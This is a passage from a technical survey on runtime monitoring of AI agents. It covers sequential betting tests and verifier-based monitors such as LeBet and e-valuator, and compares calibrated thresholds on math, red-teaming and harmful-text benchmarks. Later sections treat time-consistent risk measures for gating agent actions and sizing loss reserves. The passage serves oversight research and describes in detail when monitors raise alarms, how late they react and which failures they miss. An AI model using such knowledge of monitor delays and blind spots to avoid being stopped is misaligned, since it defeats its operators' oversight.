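*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this correction for a monitor that learns its warning signs from past runs. The monitor, LeBet, combines seven rules about failed tool calls, repeated actions and similar signs into one yes-or-no warning per step. Warnings are common even in successful runs, so the reference rate is 78%. Each warning multiplies the score by about 1.07, and each quiet step multiplies it by 0.77. The line is at 100, so the score takes over 70 steps to reach it even if every step produces a warning.

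On 120 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, LeBet stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. The false-alarm rate, 13.6% here, can exceed α = 0.01 because α limits only the false alarms that arise by chance in the betting. The training also allowed 10% of successful runs to have unusually high warning rates, and a small α does not limit false alarms in those runs. With only 22 successful runs, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 3% to 35%.

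### Estimating the rate and clearing the agent

An operator may also want to know how high the rate is. The operator can compute a separate running score for the evidence against each possible rate and keep the rates whose scores have not reached 1/α. The resulting range is a confidence sequence. With probability at least 1 − α, it contains the true rate at every moment of the run. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) points out that it is also an ordinary confidence interval at any fixed time.

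If the agent has caused five events in 100 actions, and the gambler bets on 5% in each game, the games rule out every rate below about 1.3%. A conventional calculation, made only once at the end of the week, would rule out every rate below 2.0%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, covers any quantity with known limits, such as a refund's loss as a share of the maximum refund. For a candidate average m, the factor for an observed value x is 1 + λ(x − m), where λ is the stake the gambler chooses before seeing x.

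The operator can also reverse the hypotheses, so that α limits false clearances. If the hypothesis is that the rate is at least 5% and the gambler bets on 1%, each clean action multiplies the score by 1.04 and each event divides it by 5. The agent is then cleared after 73 clean actions in a row, or after 112 clean actions if it also causes one event. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses this reversed test to decide when a language model may act on its answer. For each of 15 confidence cut-offs, it keeps a separate e-process to test the hypothesis that acting above that cut-off is unsafe.

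### Predicting whether a run will fail

Yes-or-no events discard a lot of information. Many developers run a verifier beside the agent, a second model that estimates after each step how likely the run is to succeed. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn these estimates into a test of the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Their evidence score compares how often failed and successful runs produce the verifier scores seen so far:

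M_t = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step. From the scores so far, it estimates the probability g that the run will succeed. If a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 40% chance of success, the evidence score is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The score reaches 20 when that chance falls to about 17%.

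If the probabilities were exact, Ville's inequality would justify an alarm threshold of 1/α. The estimates contain errors, so e-valuator instead calibrates the threshold on the highest evidence scores from successful past runs. For a 5% limit on false alarms, this requires at least 116 such runs. The calibration works with any score, so the guarantee no longer depends on the betting argument. That argument is used only to choose a score that grows quickly in failing runs.

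Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions. The agents were two tool-calling systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several lookups, the results at a limit of 40% were:

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
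|---|---|---|
| Stop if the verifier's estimate falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Evidence score, line at 1/α, randomly lowered at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| Evidence score, calibrated line (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's estimate, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The first method uses a run's chance of success as if it were the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. Even if both estimates are exactly right, a rule that stops every run with a chance below 1% will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because about half of them come from the group with a 0.5% chance.

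E-valuator also stopped failing runs earlier. On the MATH problem set at a 30% limit, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. The token savings were modest. On MATH, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, but skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the accuracy. The best result on any problem set was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

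### A single calibrated threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) tests whether the evidence score is worth the extra work by comparing e-valuator with a simpler monitor. The simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's estimate falls below a single threshold, calibrated on past runs. The paper tries two calibrations: one keeps false alarms within the limit on average, and a stricter one does so for nearly all calibration samples. It compares both versions with e-valuator, once using e-valuator's calibrated line and once using the theoretical line at 1/α.

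The first test used MATH solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit except when e-valuator used the theoretical line on Mistral, where it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. The stricter threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as e-valuator with the calibrated line. On average, the thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a solution, and both versions of e-valuator raised them much later.

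Two further tests covered harmful text. E-valuator with the calibrated line caught the most cases in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, where people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and were again faster on both. The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. On FineHarm, the verifier had been trained for the task and the monitors caught nearly everything, while on the red-teaming conversations, with a general-purpose verifier, they all stayed below 80%. (Replacing the verifier on MATH with Mistral's own confidence in its words cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% limit.)

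The formula for the evidence score explains much of the delay. When only 26% of runs succeed, failure is already likely, so the classifier must put the chance of success below 1.7% before the score reaches 20, compared with 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier rarely has grounds for an estimate below 1.7% early in a solution. When g is near zero, small errors in it also have a large effect on the score, which may help explain the excess false alarms on Mistral. A threshold on the verifier's estimate can react to one bad step, whereas the evidence score also depends on all the earlier steps.

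These results seem to conflict with those of Sadhuka and colleagues, whose calibrated threshold was slower than e-valuator. The two studies used different verifiers, and one threshold may be enough when the verifier is good. The way delay was measured may also explain some of the conflict. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late looks slower.

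The two groups also disagree about missed failures. Schirmer and colleagues say that e-valuator can limit only false alarms, while their threshold can limit either kind of error. Sadhuka and colleagues say that exchanging the two hypotheses would make e-valuator limit missed failures instead. This works, but the resulting monitor treats every run as failing until there is enough evidence that it is succeeding, so it is of little use for deciding when to interrupt.

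### A line that moves

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varies the line over time, rather than keeping it at 1/α, in a monitor for robots and other physical systems. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average as the system moves. B is therefore a supermartingale, and by Ville's argument a system that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But engineers often train B on data, and it may be wrong once the robot is in use.

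The monitor tests the hypothesis that B does not increase on average. After each step, it multiplies the evidence score by 1 + λ × (change in B), where λ is the stake. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 gives a factor of 1.1. The monitor raises λ when B has been rising recently and sets it to zero when B has been falling, so a long quiet period does not gradually reduce the score. It also keeps λ at or below 1/B, which prevents the score from becoming negative.

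For a run of at most K steps, the line at step t is

a^(K−t)/α

The scaling parameter a determines its shape. At a = 1, the line is constant. If a is above 1, the line starts higher and falls to 1/α at the end, and if a is below 1, it starts lower and rises to 1/α. For any a, the false-alarm probabilities satisfy

Σ a^(K−s) P(first alarm at step s) ≤ α

The proof reuses the gambler's argument. An alarm at step s means the score is at least a^(K−s)/α, and the average score on stopping is at most 1. So if we weight the probability of an alarm at each step s by a^(K−s), the sum is at most α. If a is at least 1, every weight is at least 1, so the total false-alarm probability is also at most α. If a is below 1, the early weights are smaller, and the total can be as high as α/a^(K−1).

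Cao and colleagues describe each setting by K ln a, which shows how far the line starts above or below its final value. The middle columns below are for 400 steps with α = 0.05. The last column is for a robot arm, with 300 steps and α = 0.1.

| K ln a | Line at start | Limit on false alarms | Highest measured false-alarm rate | Faulty robot runs that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.4 | 13.6% | 3.5% | 10.6% |
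| 0 (a = 1) | 20 | 5% | 0.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1,092 | 5% | 0.1% | 36.1% |

The false-alarm rates come from a simulated system with a valid certificate, and each is the highest for any of 1,000 starting points. A second system with a valid certificate produced no alarms. On two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded the limit for about 80% of starting points. With a simpler monitor that tracks only the ratio of B to its starting value, that share was 18% to 28%.

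Cao and colleagues ran the robot arm under a pretrained control model and introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without a monitor, the arm left its safe zone in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 19 runs with the lowest early line, and none of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the zone within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. On one of the systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none became unsafe, so an alarm doesn't always mean danger.

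With K ln a = 4, the probability of a false alarm in the first half of the run is at most 0.7%, close to the 0.6% that O'Brien-Fleming-type spending allows. A trial that spends little α early gets lower thresholds later, but this line ends at 1/α for any a. Raising the early part can only delay or remove alarms, so it is worthwhile only if early alarms are especially disruptive. Cao and colleagues also show that a fixed line that falls below 1/α at any step can't guarantee the false-alarm limit for every evidence score. An operator who wants earlier alarms must therefore accept more false ones, as in the first row, or find better evidence.

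### One lasting question or a new one for each action

An e-process suits a hypothesis about a whole run whose length is not known in advance, such as "at most 1% of this agent's actions cause harm." Testing each action separately cannot evaluate that hypothesis. If an acceptable agent causes harm in 1% of its actions, a harmful action has a p-value of 0.01. Splitting α = 0.05 equally over 100 actions gives each test a threshold of 0.0005, so no single harmful action would ever raise an alarm.

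Per-step spending suits a separate claim about each action, such as "the loss from this deletion will stay within its reserve." A thousand correct refunds are no evidence about an agent's first deletion, and the 1%-against-5% score cannot cross its line before the second harmful event. (Ville's inequality does have a use in setting reserves, since it can limit a run's total loss when the operator calculates them with the entropic risk measure, which gives large losses extra weight.)

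If the question starts over with each episode, the operator can combine the two methods by giving every episode its own score and a share of α. This works for long episodes. But with 20 customer conversations a week, each has a level of 0.0025, so its score must reach 400. In a conversation of five actions, four would have to be harmful for that to happen. For short episodes, the operator should keep one score across all of them and use the gate to check individual actions.

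## Choosing a risk measure that does not reverse its own rankings

A designer who wants to limit the size of losses as well as their frequency can use CVaR, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. But if a gate recalculates CVaR as information arrives, its later decisions can contradict its earlier ones.

### A reversal with four outcomes

Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel. Tomorrow the courier will confirm whether it was lost or delivered, which are equally likely. Under plan X, the company bears the loss, which is $10 if the parcel was lost and nothing if it was delivered. Under plan Y, the agent files an insurance claim. Half the time the insurer covers everything, and otherwise the company bears the loss plus a $1 fee. The gate measures risk as the average of the worst half of the outcomes.

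| Plan | Losses if lost | Losses if delivered | Risk today | Risk tomorrow, if lost | Risk tomorrow, if delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 11, 0 | 1, 0 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

Today the gate approves Y, because Y's risk is 6 and X's is 10. Tomorrow it will rate X as safer, whatever the courier reports. If the agent can withdraw the claim for 50 cents, the gate will then have it withdraw after either report, since a certain loss of $10.50 is less than a risk of 11 and a certain loss of $0.50 is less than a risk of 1. In all four outcomes, the company loses 50 cents more than it would have under X.

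The gate's probabilities are correct throughout. The ranking reverses because "the worst half" refers to different outcomes on the two days. Today, Y's worst half contains the $11 loss and the $1 loss, which average $6. Once the parcel is known to be lost, the $1 loss is no longer possible and the worst half contains only the $11 loss.

The same thing happens with smaller fractions. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) gives a two-step problem in which the measure is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The plan that is best at the start has a risk of −0.7 (a gain), because its worst 10% combines a 1% chance of losing 2 with a 9% chance of gaining 1. The runner-up has a risk of 0. But if the run reaches a particular state, continuing with the original plan has a risk of 2, while switching to the runner-up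 has a risk of 0.

A time-consistent risk measure rules out these reversals. If two plans have the same losses up to some later time, and plan A is no riskier than plan B in every state that can occur at that time, A must be no riskier than B now.

### Rules for valuing one step

The usual way to get such a measure is to value one step at a time. A conditional risk mapping, written ρ, turns the next step's uncertain loss into a single number, given what is known now. It assigns 0 to a loss that is certain to be 0. Four further axioms are common, where Z and W are uncertain losses:

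| Axiom | Statement | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ W in every next state, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W) | If a backup can only reduce the loss from a deletion, adding one never raises the risk |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + m) = ρ(Z) + m for any amount m already known | A certain $40 fee adds exactly $40 |
| Locality | The value in a state depends only on losses that can still follow | Once the parcel is lost, losses after a delivery don't count |
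| Convexity | ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)W) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(W), for λ from 0 to 1 | Splitting a payment between two processors is no riskier than the average of using either alone |

Time consistency does not imply locality, so locality needs its own axiom even though it may seem obvious. *Process-Based Risk Measures for Observable and Partially Observable Discrete-Time Controlled Systems* (Fan and Ruszczyński, 2014) constructs a time-consistent measure that values each of two states by the expected loss in the other. Applied to plan X, it would give 0 when the parcel is lost and a $10 loss is certain, and 10 when the parcel is delivered and nothing can be lost.

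Of the four axioms, quantiles violate only convexity. Suppose each of two payment processors has a 4% chance of losing a $100 payment, and they never fail together. The 95% quantile of the loss is $0 with either processor. If the agent sends $50 through each, it has an 8% chance of losing $50, so the quantile rises to $50. A gate that compared plans by this quantile would discourage the agent from spreading its risk. CVaR satisfies all four axioms when the gate calculates it for one step at a time.

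### Working backwards from the end

A nested risk measure applies one-step mappings in reverse order. Let V_T be the total loss once the run has ended at time T. The value at each earlier time is

V_t = ρ_t(V_{t+1})

For the parcel, the gate first values the two possible states tomorrow, which gives 10 and 0 for plan X and 11 and 1 for plan Y. It then takes the worst half of those two equally likely values, which is 10 for X and 11 for Y. The gate therefore approves X today and keeps it tomorrow.

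Monotonicity is enough to prove that this always works. If plan A has a value no higher than plan B's in every state at time t + 1, then

V_t(A) = ρ_t(V_{t+1}(A)) ≤ ρ_t(V_{t+1}(B)) = V_t(B)

Repeating the step carries the ranking back to the start of the run.

Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that time-consistent risk measures essentially have to be built from one-step mappings. As Fan and Ruszczyński restate the theorem, a measure that assigns 0 to a run without losses is translation-invariant and time-consistent if and only if its value at every time equals the current loss plus a monotone one-step mapping of its value at the next time. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, compare this to buying insurance one period at a time. Each mapping gives the premium for the next period, and the premium can depend on everything that has happened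 so far.

The same recursion tells the gate what to do. If c(s, a) is the immediate loss from taking action a in state s, and s′ is the uncertain next state, the dynamic programming equation is

V_t(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + ρ_t(V_{t+1}(s′))]

The gate solves the problem backward, from the last step to the first. If it can choose between X and Y again after the courier's report, it picks X in both states, and today's value is 10. The gate will then carry out the plan that was approved.

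A time-consistent risk measure can still allow a wasteful plan when its value ties with that of a better plan. Suppose the gate could also waste $5 whenever the parcel turns out to have been delivered. Under plan X, the two later values would be 10 and 5 instead of 10 and 0, but the worst half would still be 10. A gate that compared plans only by today's value could approve the wasteful one. Shapiro and Pichler give an example of this kind for the worst case and note that it also works for nested CVaR. Solving the equation backwards avoids the problem, because the gate then minimises the risk in every state. Mixing some expected loss into each one-step mapping also avoids it, because any saving then lowers the value.

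An operator can also use a nested measure as a limit. Chow and Pavone, in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, minimise expected cost while keeping a separate nested risk at or below a threshold. The controller includes the remaining threshold in the state. At each step it assigns a new threshold to every possible next state so that the current loss plus the one-step risk of the new thresholds does not exceed the old threshold. If the threshold is $10 and there is no immediate loss, the worst-half mapping allows each of two equally likely next states at most $10. Using expected loss instead, the controller could allow $15 in one state and $5 in the other.

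### Comparing the candidates

Expected loss and the worst case are both time-consistent, but each is too extreme for most agents. Under expected loss, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $100. Under the worst case, nearly every database command looks catastrophic, and the value depends on which outcomes the designer listed as possible.

Nested CVaR lies between them, although in the parcel example it equals the worst case because each step has only two outcomes. It differs from static CVaR, which applies the same fraction to the total loss of the run. Shapiro and Pichler note that the nested version is often larger, but not always. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and a $10 loss is certain in the first and has a 25% chance in each of the others. The overall probability of the loss is one half, so the static worst-half average is $10. The worst-half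 averages within the states are $10, $5 and $5. The worst half of the states is the first and half of another, so the nested value is (10 + 0.5 × 5)/1.5, or about $8.33.

The entropic risk measure weights large losses exponentially:

ρ_γ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]

When γ is small, this is close to the expected loss plus γ/2 times the variance. As γ grows, it rises and approaches the worst-case loss.

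Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, apply a mixture of expectation and CVaR to each step's immediate reward, then average over the histories that could lead to that step. They prove that the resulting measure is time-consistent. With all the weight on CVaR, the measure is 5 for X and 6 for Y.

In the parcel example, the courier's report shows whether plan X loses $10 or nothing, so every measure then gives the plan the same value, either 10 or 0.

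| Measure | X today | Y today | Y if lost | Y if delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Static CVaR, worst half | 10 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Nested CVaR, worst half | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Yu and Shen, CVaR only | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Entropic, γ = 0.1 per dollar | 6.20 | 4.24 | 6.94 | 0.51 |
| Entropic, γ = 1 per dollar | 9.31 | 9.61 | 10.31 | 0.62 |

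Only static CVaR reverses its ranking. Expected loss and the entropic measure with γ = 0.1 both rank Y first today and still do if the parcel is lost. Yu and Shen's measure also avoids the reversal, but it leaves out the risk of ending up in a bad state. It values X at its expected loss of $5, as if the company didn't mind whether the courier's report was good or bad.

### Why the entropic measure is special

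The value of plan Y under nested CVaR depends on when the gate receives information. If nobody sees the courier's report before the claim is settled, there is only one step, and Y's value is 6. If the gate receives the report before settlement, the value is 11, although the four possible losses and their probabilities are unchanged. Nested CVaR could therefore assign different values to an agent that reports after every tool call and one that reports only at the end, even if their losses were identical.

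The entropic measure doesn't have this problem. Applying it in two steps gives

exp(γV_t) = E[exp(γV_{t+1}) | H_t] = E[exp(γL) | H_t]

where H_t is the history up to time t. The intermediate step disappears, because averaging a conditional average gives the overall average. With γ = 0.1, plan Y is worth 4.24 whether or not the gate sees the report.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic family is the only one with this combination of properties. They start from measures that are monotone, translation-invariant and 0 for a loss of 0. They then add three conditions:

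1. Law invariance: the value at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total loss.
2. Time consistency: valuing the loss in stages gives the same result as valuing it all at once.
3. Relevance: any event that has a positive probability and causes a loss has a positive risk.

A measure meets all three if and only if it is entropic for some γ, where γ = 0 gives the expected loss and γ = ∞ gives the worst case. The theorem also allows negative γ, which rewards risk-taking, but convexity excludes it.

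The proof reduces every uncertain loss to a series of small coin tosses. Each toss wins or loses a small amount ε and includes a fixed payment that makes its risk exactly zero. Law invariance and time consistency imply that a sequence of such tosses also has zero risk under any stopping rule. By choosing a suitable rule, Kupper and Schachermayer can imitate the distribution of any bounded loss as closely as they like. The measure's value for tiny coin tosses therefore determines its value for every bounded loss, and a single number, γ, describes its value for the tosses.

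The theorem also assumes that losses are bounded and that every period brings fresh randomness rich enough to produce any distribution. The bound matters in practice because if losses follow a Pareto distribution with no cap, the entropic risk is infinite for every γ above zero. Dropping translation invariance and adding some continuity conditions makes other measures possible, each equal to the guaranteed amount that has the same expected utility as the uncertain one.

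Law invariance is the condition most open to dispute. Fan and Ruszczyński consider this version too restrictive to be much use in practical control problems. They require only that each one-step value depend on the distribution of what can happen next, and nested CVaR satisfies that. Their version suits a gate whose checkpoints are fixed, such as one check per tool call. If the agent can influence the number of checkpoints, the stronger condition is worth having, because without it the agent can change its measured risk without changing its losses.

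The theorem also implies that, under the entropic measure, the risk of two independent losses is the sum of their separate risks. The operator can therefore calculate the risk of 100 independent refunds one by one and add the results.

### Choosing γ

γ is measured in units of 1/money, so it has to change when the currency or the unit does. Suppose an operator sets γ to 0.1 per dollar, and a developer later converts the ledger to cents without changing the setting. The value of plan X rises from $6.20 to $9.93, and that of plan Y from $4.24 to $10.86. The gate now ranks X as safer, although nothing about the parcel has changed. The correct new setting would have been 0.001 per cent.

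Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case don't depend on the unit in this way, because doubling every loss doubles their value. Measures with this property that also satisfy monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity are called coherent. By Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, expected loss and the worst case are the only coherent measures that are both law-invariant and time-consistent. An operator who wants a time-consistent measure between these two must give up either law invariance or independence from the unit.

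One way to set γ is to ask what the operator would pay to avoid a familiar risk. If they would pay at most $60 to remove a 10% chance of losing $300, then γ is about 0.005 per dollar. It helps to check this value on larger losses before using it. The same γ implies that the operator would pay up to about $2,080 to remove a 1% chance of losing $3,000, even though the expected loss is $30 in both cases. An operator who finds that absurd needs a smaller γ or a cap on the loss.

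The operator can also derive γ from an error probability. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define the entropic value at risk for rewards. For losses, it is the smallest value, over all positive γ, of

(1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] + log(1/α)/γ

For any fixed γ, the loss exceeds this sum with probability at most α. The best γ minimizes the sum. For 100 independent exponential losses with a mean of $1 and α = 0.05, it is about 0.21 per dollar. The operator has to calculate γ before the run and keep it fixed. Recalculating it at every step would bring back the reversals, because that amounts to using the entropic value at risk, which is law-invariant but is not an entropic measure with a fixed γ.

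The entropic risk can also be read as an allowance for mistaken probabilities. It equals the maximum, over all alternative probability models, of the expected loss minus a penalty for how far the model departs from the operator's own. The penalty is the relative entropy between the two models, divided by γ. A small γ penalizes departures heavily, which suits an operator with good data. A larger γ guards against errors in the forecast and is often more realistic for a new agent.

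### When static CVaR is the right objective

Some operators do care about the total for the run. If a company wants to know how much it loses in the worst 5% of weeks, static CVaR measures that directly and a nested measure does not. The reversals then matter only if something acts on the later valuations. A gate is a program, so the operator can have it choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which economists call precommitment.

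The following formula makes it workable. If κ is the worst fraction, then

CVaR(L) = min over u of [u + E[(L − u)₊]/κ]

where (L − u)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds u, or 0 if it doesn't. Once the operator has found the best u and fixed it, the gate only has to minimise an expected value, the expected excess over u, and expected values are time-consistent.

In the parcel example, suppose the agent can file a claim and withdraw it free of charge tomorrow. The best u is 0, so the gate minimises the expected loss. It keeps the claim if the parcel was lost, because the expected loss is 5.5 rather than 10, and withdraws it if the parcel was delivered, because the expected loss is 0 rather than 0.5. The possible losses are then 11, 0, 0 and 0. The worst half averages 5.5, which is better than either X or Y alone, and the gate never departs from its plan.

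When losses build up over many actions, the gate must also remember how much it has already lost. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, add the accumulated loss x to the state and replace each immediate loss c with

f(x + c) − f(x)

where f is the expression inside the minimum before averaging, u + (x − u)₊/κ. When these differences are added up over the run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave f of the total loss minus f(0). Ordinary dynamic programming then works again. Chávez and Li prove that the best policy needs nothing from the history except the current state and the accumulated loss.

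Such a gate becomes risk-neutral after heavy losses, which is when most operators would want more caution. Suppose u is $1,000 and the agent's next action is its last. If the agent has lost nothing so far, a $600 loss has no effect on the objective. If it has already lost $800, a further $300 loss adds $100 to the objective. Once it has lost more than $1,000, every further dollar counts equally, so a 1% chance of losing another $10,000 counts the same as a certain $100 loss. A hard stop at the loss budget B would prevent the worst of this.

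Shapiro and Pichler raise a more basic objection, that a good decision today should not depend on outcomes that can no longer occur. The value of u does depend on them, because it includes outcomes that were possible only at the start. Precommitment also fails if people can override the gate. A reviewer who sees plan Y after the parcel is lost will judge it on what can happen next, and may well cancel the claim.

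### Corrected algorithms and recent work

Adding accumulated loss to the state means the gate must track a continuous quantity with no natural upper limit, which many researchers considered impractical. From 2015 they often tracked a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. This level is the fraction of worst outcomes that counts, and it changes as information arrives. For plan X, today's worst half consists of both outcomes in which the parcel is lost, so the fraction becomes 100% if the parcel is lost and 0% if it is delivered.

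Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that algorithms built on this idea can choose the wrong policy, however finely they divide the risk level. Their counterexample has two equally likely states, and the objective is to maximise the average gain over the worst half of outcomes. In the first state, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble that loses 50 with 40% probability and gains 100 otherwise. In the second, it always gains 10. The worst half averages 0 if the agent takes 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best achievable value is 0, but the published method gives 4.

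CVaR is equivalent to letting an imaginary opponent shift probability towards the bad outcomes, within limits. The real agent must fix its policy before the opponent moves, but the published method in effect lets it choose its action afterwards. This error makes the result look better than any actual policy can achieve. The method gives the correct CVaR when the policy is fixed and doesn't respond to the risk level, because the agent then has no choice to make after the opponent moves. Hau and colleagues also confirmed that the error does not affect methods that track accumulated rewards.

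In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the failures to policies whose calculated value differs from their true CVaR. They also found a problem where no single policy that responds to the risk level is best for every starting level. Researchers had hoped to train one such policy and let users choose their level of caution later. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target level, so an operator who changes the target from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 5% should expect to train again.

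Work in 2026 has mostly returned to accumulated loss. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to optimise static CVaR when a model learns from unreliable human judgments. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that the reformulated problem gives the learner very sparse feedback. Developers often cope with this by capping rewards or by adjusting the risk level during training.

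Some problems don't need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers when to stop a process whose payoff depends only on the time and the current state. Once u is fixed, the best rule needs only those two things. The same result could apply to halting an agent if the loss from halting depends only on the current state of the database, but not if the agent has been paying refunds all week, because those losses add up.

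Nested measures have been hard to compute mainly because the gate must simulate a new set of possible futures for every state it visits within a simulation. Coache and colleagues avoid this by training neural networks to estimate the one-step risks from complete runs. They tested their method on trading and portfolio problems. Yu and Shen tested theirs on a 10-state problem and a seven-state random walk, both far simpler than a language-model agent's environment.

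The amount of data these methods need is another obstacle. Chávez and Li's general bound on the number of samples needed to find a good policy grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, the fourth power of the number of steps, and the square of 1/κ. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by 16, and using the worst 5% instead of the expected loss multiplies it by 400. To make any of these methods practical, an operator would have to reduce the agent's state to a few quantities, such as the class of action, the amount at stake and the loss so far.

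## Time-consistent measures and static reserves compared

An operator using a nested measure needs to forecast the losses in every state the run might reach, while a static reserve requires only one number, chosen before the agent starts. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much money each approach ties up and what the operator gets in return.

### Three static reserves

The simplest static reserve is the worst-case sum, which adds up the largest loss each planned action could cause. A $300 refund whose safe default is a $5 draft can lose at most $295, so 100 such refunds need $29,500. If these caps are right, the loss cannot exceed the reserve, and the operator needs no probabilities and no error budget. But the operator must set aside enough money for a week in which every refund is fraudulent, however unlikely that is. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement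 Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes the same drawback in planning algorithms, where guarding against a very unlikely worst case can make the results worse in the vast majority of cases.

Some operators hold a reserve that covers only the riskiest single action they allow. Chen proves that allowing an agent one more irreversible action raises this reserve only if the new action is riskier than everything already permitted. If the agent may already drop a table worth $50,000, letting it issue $5,000 refunds leaves the reserve at $50,000, even though issuing a refund is riskier than drafting one.

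An operator who can forecast the week's total loss can reserve a quantile or the CVaR of that total. Suppose 2% of the refunds are fraudulent, independently of each other. The expected loss is $590. The 95% quantile is $1,475, or five frauds, so a reserve of that amount covers the total in at least 95% of weeks. A reserve equal to the 95% CVaR, $1,597, also covers the average loss over the worst 5% of weeks. Both guarantees apply to the week's total as forecast on Monday morning. They don't cover any particular refund, and they may no longer hold by Wednesday.

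A flat cap refuses every action above a fixed amount. With a $50 cap, 100 refunds can lose at most $5,000, but the total loss has no limit unless the operator also limits the number of refunds. The cap doesn't account for risk. It allows a $45 refund to an obvious fraudster and blocks a $300 refund even if the courier has confirmed the loss in writing. It also can't be applied to a deletion, which has no amount to compare with it. However, a flat cap is a clear rule that leaves little room for dispute. The gate in Chen's experiments uses one to separate small payments from large ones. This cap stays the same however much budget remains, because otherwise an operator with a large budget could start treating large refunds as small ones.

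### One hundred actions under four rules

Suppose an agent takes 100 independent actions, and the loss from each has a mean of $1 and a standard deviation of $1. The total loss has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10. Treating the losses as normally distributed makes the arithmetic easy, although real losses are rarely negative and usually have longer tails.

| Reserve | Amount | What it promises |
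|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile of the total | $116.4 | The total stays within it in 95% of weeks |
| 95% CVaR of the total | $120.6 | It equals the average total over the worst 5% of weeks |
| Nested 95% CVaR | $306.3 | Later valuations never reverse a ranking that they all share |
| Separate reserves, α_s = 0.0005 | $429 | With at least 95% probability, no action exceeds its own reserve |

The two static figures are 100 + 1.645 × 10 and 100 + 2.063 × 10. To compute the nested figure, the gate starts with the last action, whose CVaR is 1 + 2.063, or about $3.06, whatever happened before it. This amount is fixed, so the gate can use translation invariance to add it to the value one step earlier, and 100 such steps give $306.3. A separate reserve is the 99.95% quantile of one action's loss, 1 + 3.29 = $4.29.

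The static and nested figures differ because independent losses partly offset each other. Over T actions, the expected loss grows in proportion to T, but the standard deviation grows only with √T, so static CVaR adds a margin of 2.06√T to the expected loss. Nested CVaR adds 2.06 at every step, with no offsetting between actions, so its margin is 2.06T. The two are equal for a single action. For 10,000 actions, the static margin is 2% of the expected loss and the nested margin is 206%. Separate reserves grow slightly faster than nested CVaR because each action's share of α shrinks as T grows.

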